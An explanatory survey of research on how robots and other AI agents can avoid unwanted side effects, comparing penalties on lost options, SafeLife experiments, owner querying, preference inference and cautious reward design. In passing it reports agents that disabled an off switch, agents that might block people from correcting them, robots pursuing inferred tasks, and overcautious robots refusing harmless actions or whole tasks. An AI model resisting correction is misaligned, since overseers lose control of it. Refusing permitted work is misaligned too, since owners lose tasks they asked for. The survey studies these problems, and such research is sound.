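The 2019 experiments generated each goal by giving every state of a gridworld a random reward between 0 and 1, so the goals had nothing to do with side effects. Five of them were enough to keep the agent from wedging the box into the corner. Turner and colleagues take this as a sign that the ability to pursue one goal tends to increase or decrease along with the ability to pursue others, so protecting that ability for a few arbitrary goals also protects it for the goal people really have.

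The full method, with 30 goals, behaved as intended in all five of their gridworlds. Relative reachability did so in three. In the other two, the agent disabled an off switch and put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt. This is weak evidence that goals work better than states, because the two methods also differed in their baselines and in whether gains counted. The group expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used the same baseline and treated gains the same way. Relative reachability is a special case of their method, with one goal for each state.

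A later check gave less consistent results. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) let an agent act for ten steps before assigning it a new goal, then scored the whole run on that goal. They did this for 1,000 random goals in two of the gridworlds. In the one with the box, the penalized agent did better than an ordinary agent on 78% of the goals. In the other, where the side effect was bumping into a person, it did better on only 49%, and they could not explain the difference.

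### States and goals depend on the description

Both measures work without a list of forbidden changes, but they still need a description of the world. If the description of the four-state kitchen omits the vase's condition, only two states remain, "box on the left" and "box on the right". The robot can still reach both after cracking the vase, so the crack scores 0.

The size of the penalty also depends on how the description divides up the world. Suppose the kitchen contains a vase and a new sponge in its wrapper. The description records the vase as whole or cracked, and the wrapper as intact or torn in one of nine shapes. That makes 20 states, all reachable at the start. With γ = 1, cracking the vase makes 10 of them unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Tearing the wrapper fixes the shape of the tear and leaves only 2 states reachable, for a penalty of 0.9. Opening the sponge is harmless,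 yet it is penalized nearly twice as much as cracking the vase. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state its own weight, which people could teach the robot through feedback, but then people are again deciding what matters.

A robot cannot avoid this choice by treating every camera image as a separate state, because it would almost never see the same image twice. The agents in Krakovna and colleagues' experiments counted one state as unreachable from another until they had experienced a route between them. If each camera image were a state, nearly every state would count as unreachable whatever the robot did. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) describes a similar difficulty in simulated worlds with random events, where nearly every state an agent visits is new.

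Even a short list of features produces too many states to compare. If 40 objects can each be in one of two conditions, there are about a trillion possible states and more than 10²⁴ pairs of states. Krakovna and colleagues accept that the exact measure is impractical beyond gridworlds and suggest using a sample of representative states. The main practical advantage of attainable utility preservation is that it needs only one learned value function per goal.

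The auxiliary goals are themselves functions of a description of the state. Without the goal about flowers, the crack in the example above scores 0 and the slide scores 0.4. If the description leaves out the crack, adding random goals does not help, because any random reward is then the same for a whole vase and a cracked one.

Option measures can still detect some changes that a count of changed features would miss. A cracked vase leaks, so a goal that requires a dry counter is harder to achieve after the crack, even if the description doesn't include cracks. The robot could learn from experience that hitting a vase often leads to a wet counter, and the penalty would then apply to the hit itself. This works only if the description includes the water and one of the goals depends on it.

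The 2022 paper also gives a theoretical reason for keeping options open. If an agent will learn its true goal only later, the best it can do is balance the reward it expects in the meantime against its average ability to pursue the goals people might reveal, weighted by how likely each goal is. Turner and colleagues concede that this range of goals is also hard to specify. They regard the existing penalties as workable partly because the penalties seem fairly insensitive to the range chosen, but they leave a proof to future work.

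### Harms the robot could undo

The table shows both measures for the test kitchen, assuming a stepwise inaction baseline and a robot that can push in plugs, open drawers and wash boards.

| Change | Can the robot undo it? | Does it count as a lost option? |
|---|---|---|
| A: cloud | No, but it would have come anyway | No |
| B: cereal box slides | Yes | Hardly |
| C: vase cracks | No | Only if the description or a goal depends on the crack |
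| D: plug comes out | Yes, until the food thaws | Only if the robot predicts the thaw |
| E: keys go into drawer | Yes | Hardly |
| F: juice on board | Yes | Hardly, even if the description includes contamination |

Measuring lost options handles the cloud and the cereal box correctly. It can also handle the freezer if the inaction rollout covers several hours, because refreezing the peas does not restore them. But a harm that the robot could repair adds very little to the penalty, even if the robot never repairs it. For example, contaminating the chopping board removes almost none of the robot's options, because the robot can wash it. Someone may still cut salad on the board before the robot washes it.

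This problem remains whichever goals the designer picks. Turner and colleagues proved in 2020 that if an agent can get from either of two states to the other within k steps, its ability to pursue any goal differs between them by at most a fraction 1 − γᵏ of the largest possible difference. They used γ = 0.97 in their experiments, so if the robot needs five steps to put the keys back on the counter, the penalty for moving them is at most 14% of the maximum, even if the auxiliary goal is "fetch the keys".

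The penalty also depends on the robot's skills, and a more capable robot is penalized less for the same damage. If a robot's gripper cannot put a plug back in, pulling one out is a permanent loss. A robot that can order a replacement vase online loses little by cracking the old one, unless its state representation distinguishes the two vases.

The keys example shows a deeper problem. The measures protect the robot's options, but the owner is the one who loses something. The 2020 method does not model other people or agents. A designer could base the penalty on the owner's abilities instead, but would also need to account for the owner's beliefs, as the method of Klassen and colleagues does.

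Protecting the robot's abilities can work against people. According to the 2022 paper, an agent sharing an environment with people might prevent them from correcting it so that it can keep pursuing its current objective. The original method penalizes gains in ability partly to guard against this.

### One auxiliary goal in SafeLife

The largest early test of attainable utility preservation took place in SafeLife, a computer game that Wainwright and Eckersley designed for research on side effects. Its board follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and a live cell with fewer than two or more than three live neighbours dies. Small changes can therefore spread across the board.

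The agent walks around and can add or remove live cells next to it. It earns points for building patterns in marked areas or for removing red ones. It earns nothing for green patterns, many of which are fragile. Some patterns move or grow, and the agent can disrupt them just by approaching, because the cells around it freeze. A hidden score compares the green cells with where they would have been without the agent, using the earth mover's distance. A perfect score is 0, and disturbing one green pattern typically adds 4.

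Wainwright and Eckersley first tried a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. On boards with spawners, which produce new cells at random, this penalty caused interference. It gave the agent an incentive to destroy a spawner rather than let it fill an empty region.

Turner and colleagues' 2020 method derives a single auxiliary goal from the game's screen in four stages:

1. The agent acts at random for 100,000 steps and records the screen.
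2. An encoder learns by reconstruction to compress each screen, shrunk and converted to greyscale, into a single number.
3. The auxiliary goal is to make this number as high as possible. Over a million steps, a network learns how well the agent could do this after each action.
4. The agent trains on its real task for another 3.9 million steps, with a penalty for changing its ability to pursue the auxiliary goal. The weight λ rises slowly from 0.001 to 0.1.

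The penalty rises slowly, like the later displacement penalty of Ni and colleagues, so that the agent can learn the task first. Training gave the encoder no signal that green patterns mattered.

The table compares an agent that used the method with one that learned the same way but without a penalty. The last column describes a third agent, which was penalized for cells that differed from the starting state.

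| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty | Agent penalized for changed cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher | Few side effects, less reward |
| Remove red patterns | About 75% | About the same | Far fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

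The last task is the best evidence for the method. The board in that task kept changing by itself, and the method's agent disturbed far fewer green cells than the unpenalized agent and also earned more reward, while counting changed cells failed completely. On the still boards, counting changed cells prevented side effects at least about as well as the method did, because the count there is close to the hidden score, but the method interfered less with the task.

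The method did badly when the agent had to remove red patterns, leaving three quarters of the side effects. It also reduced the agent's reward on the boards with more green cells. Results varied with the random choice of levels. When the group repeated the first task while comparing settings, the same configuration left just over half of the side effects instead of 28%. With a much larger λ, the agent stopped moving.

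These results can support the view that a crude representation is enough. A penalty based on one number per screen, with no list of objects and no word for "damaged", protected patterns that nobody had pointed out. The group suspects that destroying patterns makes almost any goal harder to achieve, so even one arbitrary goal can reveal the damage. In the task with spawners, an auxiliary goal that randomly weighted the pixels of the shrunken screen, without an encoder, also removed 48% of the side effects.

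Other results from the same experiments fit this explanation less well. If each auxiliary goal stands in for the unknown true goal, using more of them should help, or at least do no harm, but in SafeLife, four or eight goals worked worse than one. Turner and colleagues also suggest that the penalty may have helped the agent learn its task faster, for reasons unrelated to preserving options.

In the main comparison, each agent trained on only eight levels and was tested on the same ones. With more levels, side effects tended to increase, and agents with the one-number encoder earned less reward. Turner and colleagues suspect that one number could not represent so many levels. With a new level in every episode, an encoder that produced 16 numbers reduced side effects without reducing reward. A crude description may therefore have been enough in the main comparison mainly because the agent saw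 so few levels. Even the worst settings caused fewer side effects than using no penalty.

In SafeLife, the patterns the agent should protect are made of the same bright cells that fill the screen, so the encoder's one-number summary of the screen probably has something to do with them. In a kitchen, that number would probably be the overall brightness, for the same reason that a short embedding keeps the cloud. The auxiliary goal would then be to make the picture as bright, or as dark, as possible. Breaking a lamp would change the robot's ability to do this, but cracking a vase would not. A kitchen can also have closed doors, invisible contamination and an owner looking for keys, none of which exist in the game.

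A limited search found no test of either measure on a robot or from camera images between 2024 and 2026. The closest recent work it found, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, applies the same form of penalty to language-model agents but replaces the learned values with scores from a group of overseers. Even the 2020 experiments used screen images only for the auxiliary goal, while the agent learned its task from the game's internal record of every cell near it. Turner and colleagues had not yet tested the method where the agent cannot observe everything relevant.

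## Who decides which features matter

Every penalty so far depends on somebody's choice of features, weights or goals. Many researchers hoped to keep this choice small. Human values are complicated and hard to write down, but the rule "don't change much" might work whatever people value, so a robot that misunderstood its owner would still do little damage. Victoria Krakovna, who led the work on relative reachability, explained this hope on the podcast AXRP, but said that a measure of impact probably can't be both useful and independent of what people value.

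### Whether a measure can be neutral

Krakovna illustrated the problem with an example from Stuart Armstrong in which a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water was ordinary, but if it was special in some way, its owner has lost something, even though the visible change is the same.

A neutral measure of lost options could separate the two cases only if the state description treats all ordinary water as the same. The robot could then refill the bucket with ordinary water but couldn't recover the special water. If the description tracked every molecule, the ordinary water would be just as impossible to recover. Deciding that one bucket of tap water is as good as another already depends on a judgement about what people want.

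The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, offered another comparison, between a butterfly whose wingbeat changes the weather a year later and someone who deliberately steers a hurricane into a city. This pair is weaker evidence against neutrality, because only steering the hurricane changes what anyone could have predicted, and Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty on probabilities can detect that change without information about what people value. That information is needed to compare a hurricane steered into a city with one steered into empty ocean.

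Krakovna doesn't think neutrality matters much. Human preferences can enter through the representation, the weights on different options, or both. This raises the objection that a robot that has to learn preferences anyway might as well learn everything people want. She tentatively answers that a separate impact penalty would make the reward function easier for people to interpret.

People can also disagree about the same change. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, argue that in a home with several people and robots, those affected determine whether a side effect is good or bad. If a robot finishes its task still holding a screwdriver, that may suit the robot but not the next person who needs it.

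Their simplest measure counts the facts a plan changes that aren't part of the robot's goal. Two others measure the effect on everyone who uses the space afterwards. One adds up the goals they could have achieved before the robot acted but no longer can, and the other adds up their plans that no longer work. Each goal or plan can have its own weight. In their example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil wherever it goes, and animals can't enter oily squares. The direct route blocks all three goals that a beaver and a raccoon might have. If the truck cleans up to three squares on the way, it blocks only one goal, though two of the animals' three original plans still fail.

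Counting failed plans works well for the lost keys. The owner can still leave the house with the keys by opening the drawer, so no goal is lost, but the plan "walk to the counter and pick up the keys" no longer works, which adds 1 to the count. Sliding the cereal box adds nothing unless it disrupts someone's plan. The cracked vase counts if someone planned to put flowers in it and the description records the crack. Someone still has to supply the list of people, goals and plans. Klassen and colleagues also note that people usually write such planning descriptions by hand for specific tasks, often without the symbols needed to represent many side effects.

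### Asking the owner

The most direct way for a robot to find out which changes matter is to ask its owner. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) sorts features into those the robot may change, those it must not change, and those it doesn't know whether it may change. The robot leaves every feature in the third group alone until the owner answers.

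Asking the owner about every feature would be tedious, so the robot first works out which answers could affect its plan. In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch, and the quickest route dirties a carpet. Two slower routes each involve moving a different box and opening a door, and the slowest goes around the boxes but still needs the door open. The robot would have no reason to change the building's third box or its other door whatever the owner said, so it considers asking about only four of the six features.

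If the robot already has a safe plan and may interrupt the owner only once, it picks the question with the smallest worst-case regret. Suppose its safe route is worth 5 points, a route over a rug is worth 9, and a route that requires moving a cereal box is worth 8. It can ask about the rug or the box:

- If it asks about the rug, the worst case is that the owner says no but would have allowed it to move the box. The robot gets 5 points instead of 8, a regret of 3.
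- If it asks about the box, the worst case is that the owner says no but would have allowed the rug to get dirty. The robot gets 5 points instead of 9, a regret of 4.

The robot therefore asks about the rug. In experiments with 1,500 simulated rooms, the group's algorithm found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, with less computation.

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, consider a robot that has no safe plan at first. In one of their examples, two routes lead to the goal. Both change feature 1, and then one changes feature 2 and the other feature 3. The chance that the owner allows a change is 0.5 for feature 1 and 0.6 for each of the others. If the robot starts with the most likely yes, it asks 2.24 questions on average. If it starts with feature 1, a no settles the matter at once, because both routes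 are then forbidden. After a yes, it asks about feature 2, and about feature 3 only if the owner refuses feature 2. The average is

1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4) = 1.7 questions.

If the owner's answers rule out every route, the robot reports that it can't do the task safely. Finding the best question takes longer as the number of features grows. In rooms with 14 carpets, it took about 41 seconds of computation per question, though the group's approximate rules did almost as well in much less time.

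These questions can't uncover a feature that is missing from the robot's list, because Zhang and colleagues assume that the robot already has its features and that the owner understands them. The robot also has no reason to ask about a feature unless it predicts that its plan will change it. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) gives the example of an agent that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it because its model doesn't include this effect.

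The robot would hardly need to ask whether it may crack the vase, since nearly every owner would say no. The difficulty is knowing that a route might crack it. If the robot asks "May I move the keys?", the owner might say yes, thinking of a few centimetres along the counter. The 2018 paper allows for more detailed permissions, such as moving a box only a short distance or opening a door if the robot closes it again, but these increase the number of possible questions. The owner might also answer "yes, but leave them where I can see them", but the algorithm could not use this new information because it only accepts yes or no answers about features it already has.

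### Reading the room

A robot can also learn from how people have arranged a room. If a vase stands in a busy hallway and is still whole, the people who live there have probably been walking around it. Shah and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm. It assumes that a person, Alice, has been acting in the room for some time, and that her reward is a weighted sum of features, θ · f(s). It then looks for the weights θ that make the room's present state s₀ most probable:

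P(s₀ given θ) = the sum of the probabilities of all histories that end in s₀

The algorithm assumes that Alice usually acts in her own interest. It adds the inferred weights to the task reward, so the robot avoids what Alice seems to have avoided.

The table compares this method with two penalties in gridworlds.

| Test | Penalty on changed features | Relative reachability | Inference from the room |
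|---|---|---|---|
| A vase on Alice's usual route | Avoids it | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| A toy train that keeps moving | Breaks it | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone |
| Apples that Alice has been collecting | Collects none | Collects none | Collects them |
| A train that needs a battery, which the task reward ignores | Lets it stop | Lets it stop | Replaces the battery |
| A vase far from Alice's route | Avoids it | Avoids it | Breaks it |

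The method did better than both penalties when a change was desirable. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that it also creates a risk that the robot will carry out a task it has inferred instead of the one it was given.

The last row shows what the method can't find. If Alice couldn't easily have broken a vase, finding it intact is little evidence that she cares about it. Suppose a robot starts out thinking she is equally likely to care or not. A vase in the hallway might have a 95% chance of surviving the week if she cares and a 10% chance if she doesn't. If it's whole, the probability that she cares rises to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10), or about 90%. A vase on a high shelf might have a 100% chance of surviving if she cares and 99% if she doesn't. Finding it whole leaves the probability at about 50%, so the robot learns almost nothing about whether she cares about it, even though it may be her most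 valuable vase.

When the algorithm wasn't given Alice's starting position, its inference covered more possible routes, including some past the distant vase, and the robot then avoided that vase. Overestimating how long she had been in the room did little harm to inferences about what to avoid, but it made the robot worse at inferring tasks, because collecting only two apples in a very long time suggested that she didn't want them much.

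In the test kitchen, an unbroken vase on a busy counter is fairly good evidence that the owner wants it unbroken. It is harder to infer what the owner wants for the keys, because the keys and the cereal box are both on the counter and a single snapshot doesn't show which the owner put there deliberately. The robot could easily decide that both should stay or that neither matters. If it watched for a week, it might see the keys back in the same place every evening, but the algorithm uses only one state.

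Shah and colleagues wrote the features by hand, including one for the number of broken vases, and gave the robot an exact model of the environment. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaces both with neural networks that learn to encode features and to work backwards from a state to the actions that probably led to it. From a single state, the algorithm could reproduce a specific skill in a physics simulator. Nobody has to list the features in this version, but the encoder's training determines which ones are kept. If the encoder leaves out cracks, the robot can't infer that the owner wants to avoid them.

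### Teaching a missing feature

People often notice a problem only when they see a robot causing it. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, use this to add features to a robot's list. In their main example, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee over a laptop, and a person pushes the arm aside. The robot's features include its distance from the table but not its distance from the laptop.

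The robot first checks whether its existing features can explain the push. If they can, it changes their weights. If the push looks close to random under any weights, the robot concludes that a feature is missing and asks the person to teach it using "feature traces". The person places the arm above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and moves it away until they're comfortable with the distance, then repeats this from other heights and in other directions.

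A neural network learns a function φ that gives every state a number between 0 and 1. Each trace provides many comparisons, because every earlier state should have a higher value than every later one. The probability that state s ranks above state s′ is

P(s above s′) = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′))

A trace with 39 states, the average in the experiments, contains 741 pairs. The method also treats the starting points of all traces as equal to one another, and does the same for their end points. Ten such traces therefore give 7,500 comparisons from a few minutes of moving an arm. The robot then uses the original push to set the new feature's weight.

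The group tested six features on a real arm, such as keeping a cup upright and staying away from a person. With ten traces each, most of the learned features closely resembled the true ones. The hardest to learn was a feature that discouraged passing between two objects. The group also compared the method with one that learns the whole reward from demonstrations of the task. The demonstrations contained more data, averaging 61 states each, but the robot learned a more accurate reward from the traces, however many it received.

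Twelve volunteers then taught three features in a simulator. Their features were much closer to an expert's than to random ones. They did not differ significantly from the expert's (p = 0.096), though a study this small could easily miss a real difference. All twelve had a technical background. The experimenters also told them which features to teach, so the study doesn't show that people can identify and teach whatever made them intervene.

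This method can add a feature that nobody had listed, but only if somebody notices the problem and the raw data contain the feature. Here the data were 27 numbers for the positions of the robot's joints and nearby objects, plus the orientation of its hand. Training on positions and orientations together worked badly, so Bobu and colleagues used only one or the other for each feature. In effect, an expert had already decided what kind of information the new feature could depend on.

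None of these numbers represents a crack. An owner also can't demonstrate a gradual path from a cracked vase to a whole one, and the group expects features with sudden jumps to be awkward to teach. Showing the robot a picture of a forbidden outcome avoids the need for a gradual path. The owner could also teach the robot to keep its distance from the vase. This prevents the crack without representing it, but the robot may then refuse to pass the vase even carefully. For the keys, a trace could start with them at the back of the drawer and end with them in plain view. But to intervene, the owner has to see the robot put the keys in the drawer, and would then already know where they are.

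A follow-up, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), adds a version in which a person teaches every feature separately and then demonstrates how to combine them. The person no longer needs to correct the robot first, but has to think of each feature in advance.

### Letting a language model choose

A language model can suggest features without an owner being present. *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (2024) introduced a method for doing this, in three steps:

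1. A captioner, a program that describes what the robot perceives, turns the state into a list of features in words, such as the types and colours of objects.
2. A language model reads the list and the instruction, and picks the features that matter for the task.
3. The system builds a reduced state from these features, and the robot learns to act on it.

*Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024) extends the method to take a user's preferences into account.

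Designers usually have the language model select what the task needs, as with the task-driven scene graphs and embeddings in earlier sections. For "put the mug on the shelf", it would probably leave out the keys. A designer could instead ask the model what in the scene the owner would not want changed. It would probably name the vase, the keys and the freezer, because people have written a great deal about broken vases and lost keys.

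A language model could suggest harms that neither the designer nor the owner has thought of. For example, it could suggest contamination from a caption that mentions raw chicken, a gripper and a chopping board. But suggesting a feature doesn't make it measurable. If the captioner reports only "white vase" both before and after the robot hits the vase and cracks it, the penalty won't reflect the crack.

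Errors in the caption limit the method further. In the tests of scene-graph systems, between 12% and 29% of the labels were wrong, and a language model can't mark a vase for protection if the captioner has labeled it a table. The model's general knowledge also doesn't cover the details of a particular household. It may include the fact that people dislike losing their keys, but not that this owner always keeps them on the counter, or that a chipped mug belonged to their grandmother.

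Overall accuracy would be as misleading here as it was for the wax, because most objects in a kitchen don't matter to the owner. A useful measure needs separate error rates for omissions and false alarms, because an omission leaves a harm unpenalized, while a false alarm makes the robot avoid a harmless change.

### Caution about unfamiliar features

If nobody can list every feature, a robot can still be careful with anything its designer didn't consider. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical designer who expects a robot to meet only dirt, grass and a target. She writes and tests a reward for these. Later the robot comes across lava, and her reward gives it an arbitrary value or none.

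Their method treats the written reward as evidence of what she wants, not as a definition of it. It assumes that she probably chose a reward that worked well where she tested it:

P(written reward given true weights w) is proportional to exp(β · (w · φ̃))

Here φ̃ is the average amount of each feature that the robot encounters when it follows the written reward in the test environment, and β is how good the designer is at writing rewards. The test environment has no lava, so the lava entry of φ̃ is zero and the weight on lava doesn't affect this probability. The robot therefore can't infer from the written reward whether the designer hates lava or loves it, and it plans for the worst weight it considers plausible.

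In the mug example from the first section, the short route scored 9.0 points and the longer one 8.6. Suppose an unfamiliar mat replaces the vase on the short route, and crossing it could be worth −10, 0 or +10 points. In the worst case the short route scores −1.0, so the robot takes the longer one and gives up 0.4 points if the mat is harmless. If the short route is the only one, the robot does nothing, because 0 is better than −1.0, and gives up 9.0 points if the mat is harmless.

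The group tested the idea on maps where 5% of the squares were lava. When the robot's features included one for lava, the method steered it away, while a robot that took the written reward literally could walk through. In a harder test, the robot received only 50 raw numbers per square, with no feature for lava. The robot using the method still avoided lava more often than the literal one. This is some evidence that a robot can respond sensibly to a feature nobody listed, at least in a small simulated world.

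Both robots did worse when their representation came from a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no label for lava, so it sometimes called a lava square a target. A kitchen robot with a fixed list of object types could miss an unfamiliar danger in the same way.

Planning for the worst case also needs a reference point, much as a side-effect penalty needs a baseline. If the starting state counts as zero under every set of weights, the robot tends to stay where it is when it's very uncertain. In preliminary tests, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got better results by assigning zero to the average features from the test environment. They suspected this worked because the new maps were similar to the old ones.

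This caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are harmless or good, such as the giant pot of gold in the group's example. If 5 in every 100 unfamiliar things in a home are harmful, a robot that avoids them all refuses 95 harmless actions to prevent 5 harmful ones. It may even refuse a whole task if every route involves something unknown. In the building that Zhang and colleagues describe in their 2020 paper, every route to the switch changes a carpet, a box or a door, so a robot that never asks won't go to the switch at all.

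Caution might prevent the crack in the vase if the robot can predict the crack and has no record of the owner accepting one. Whether caution helps with the keys depends on how the robot describes novelty. A list of objects contains nothing new, because keys and drawers are both familiar. A scene graph could flag "keys inside drawer" as a relation the robot has never seen, but it would also flag a newspaper under a bowl or a spoon in a vase, and most such combinations are harmless.

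Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will need to ask their designers follow-up questions about what they're unsure of. Asking would let a robot raise a feature that nobody had listed, as long as its sensors and representation distinguish the new thing from what it already knows. In the example with 100 unfamiliar things, the owner would have to answer up to 100 questions to prevent 95 needless refusals.
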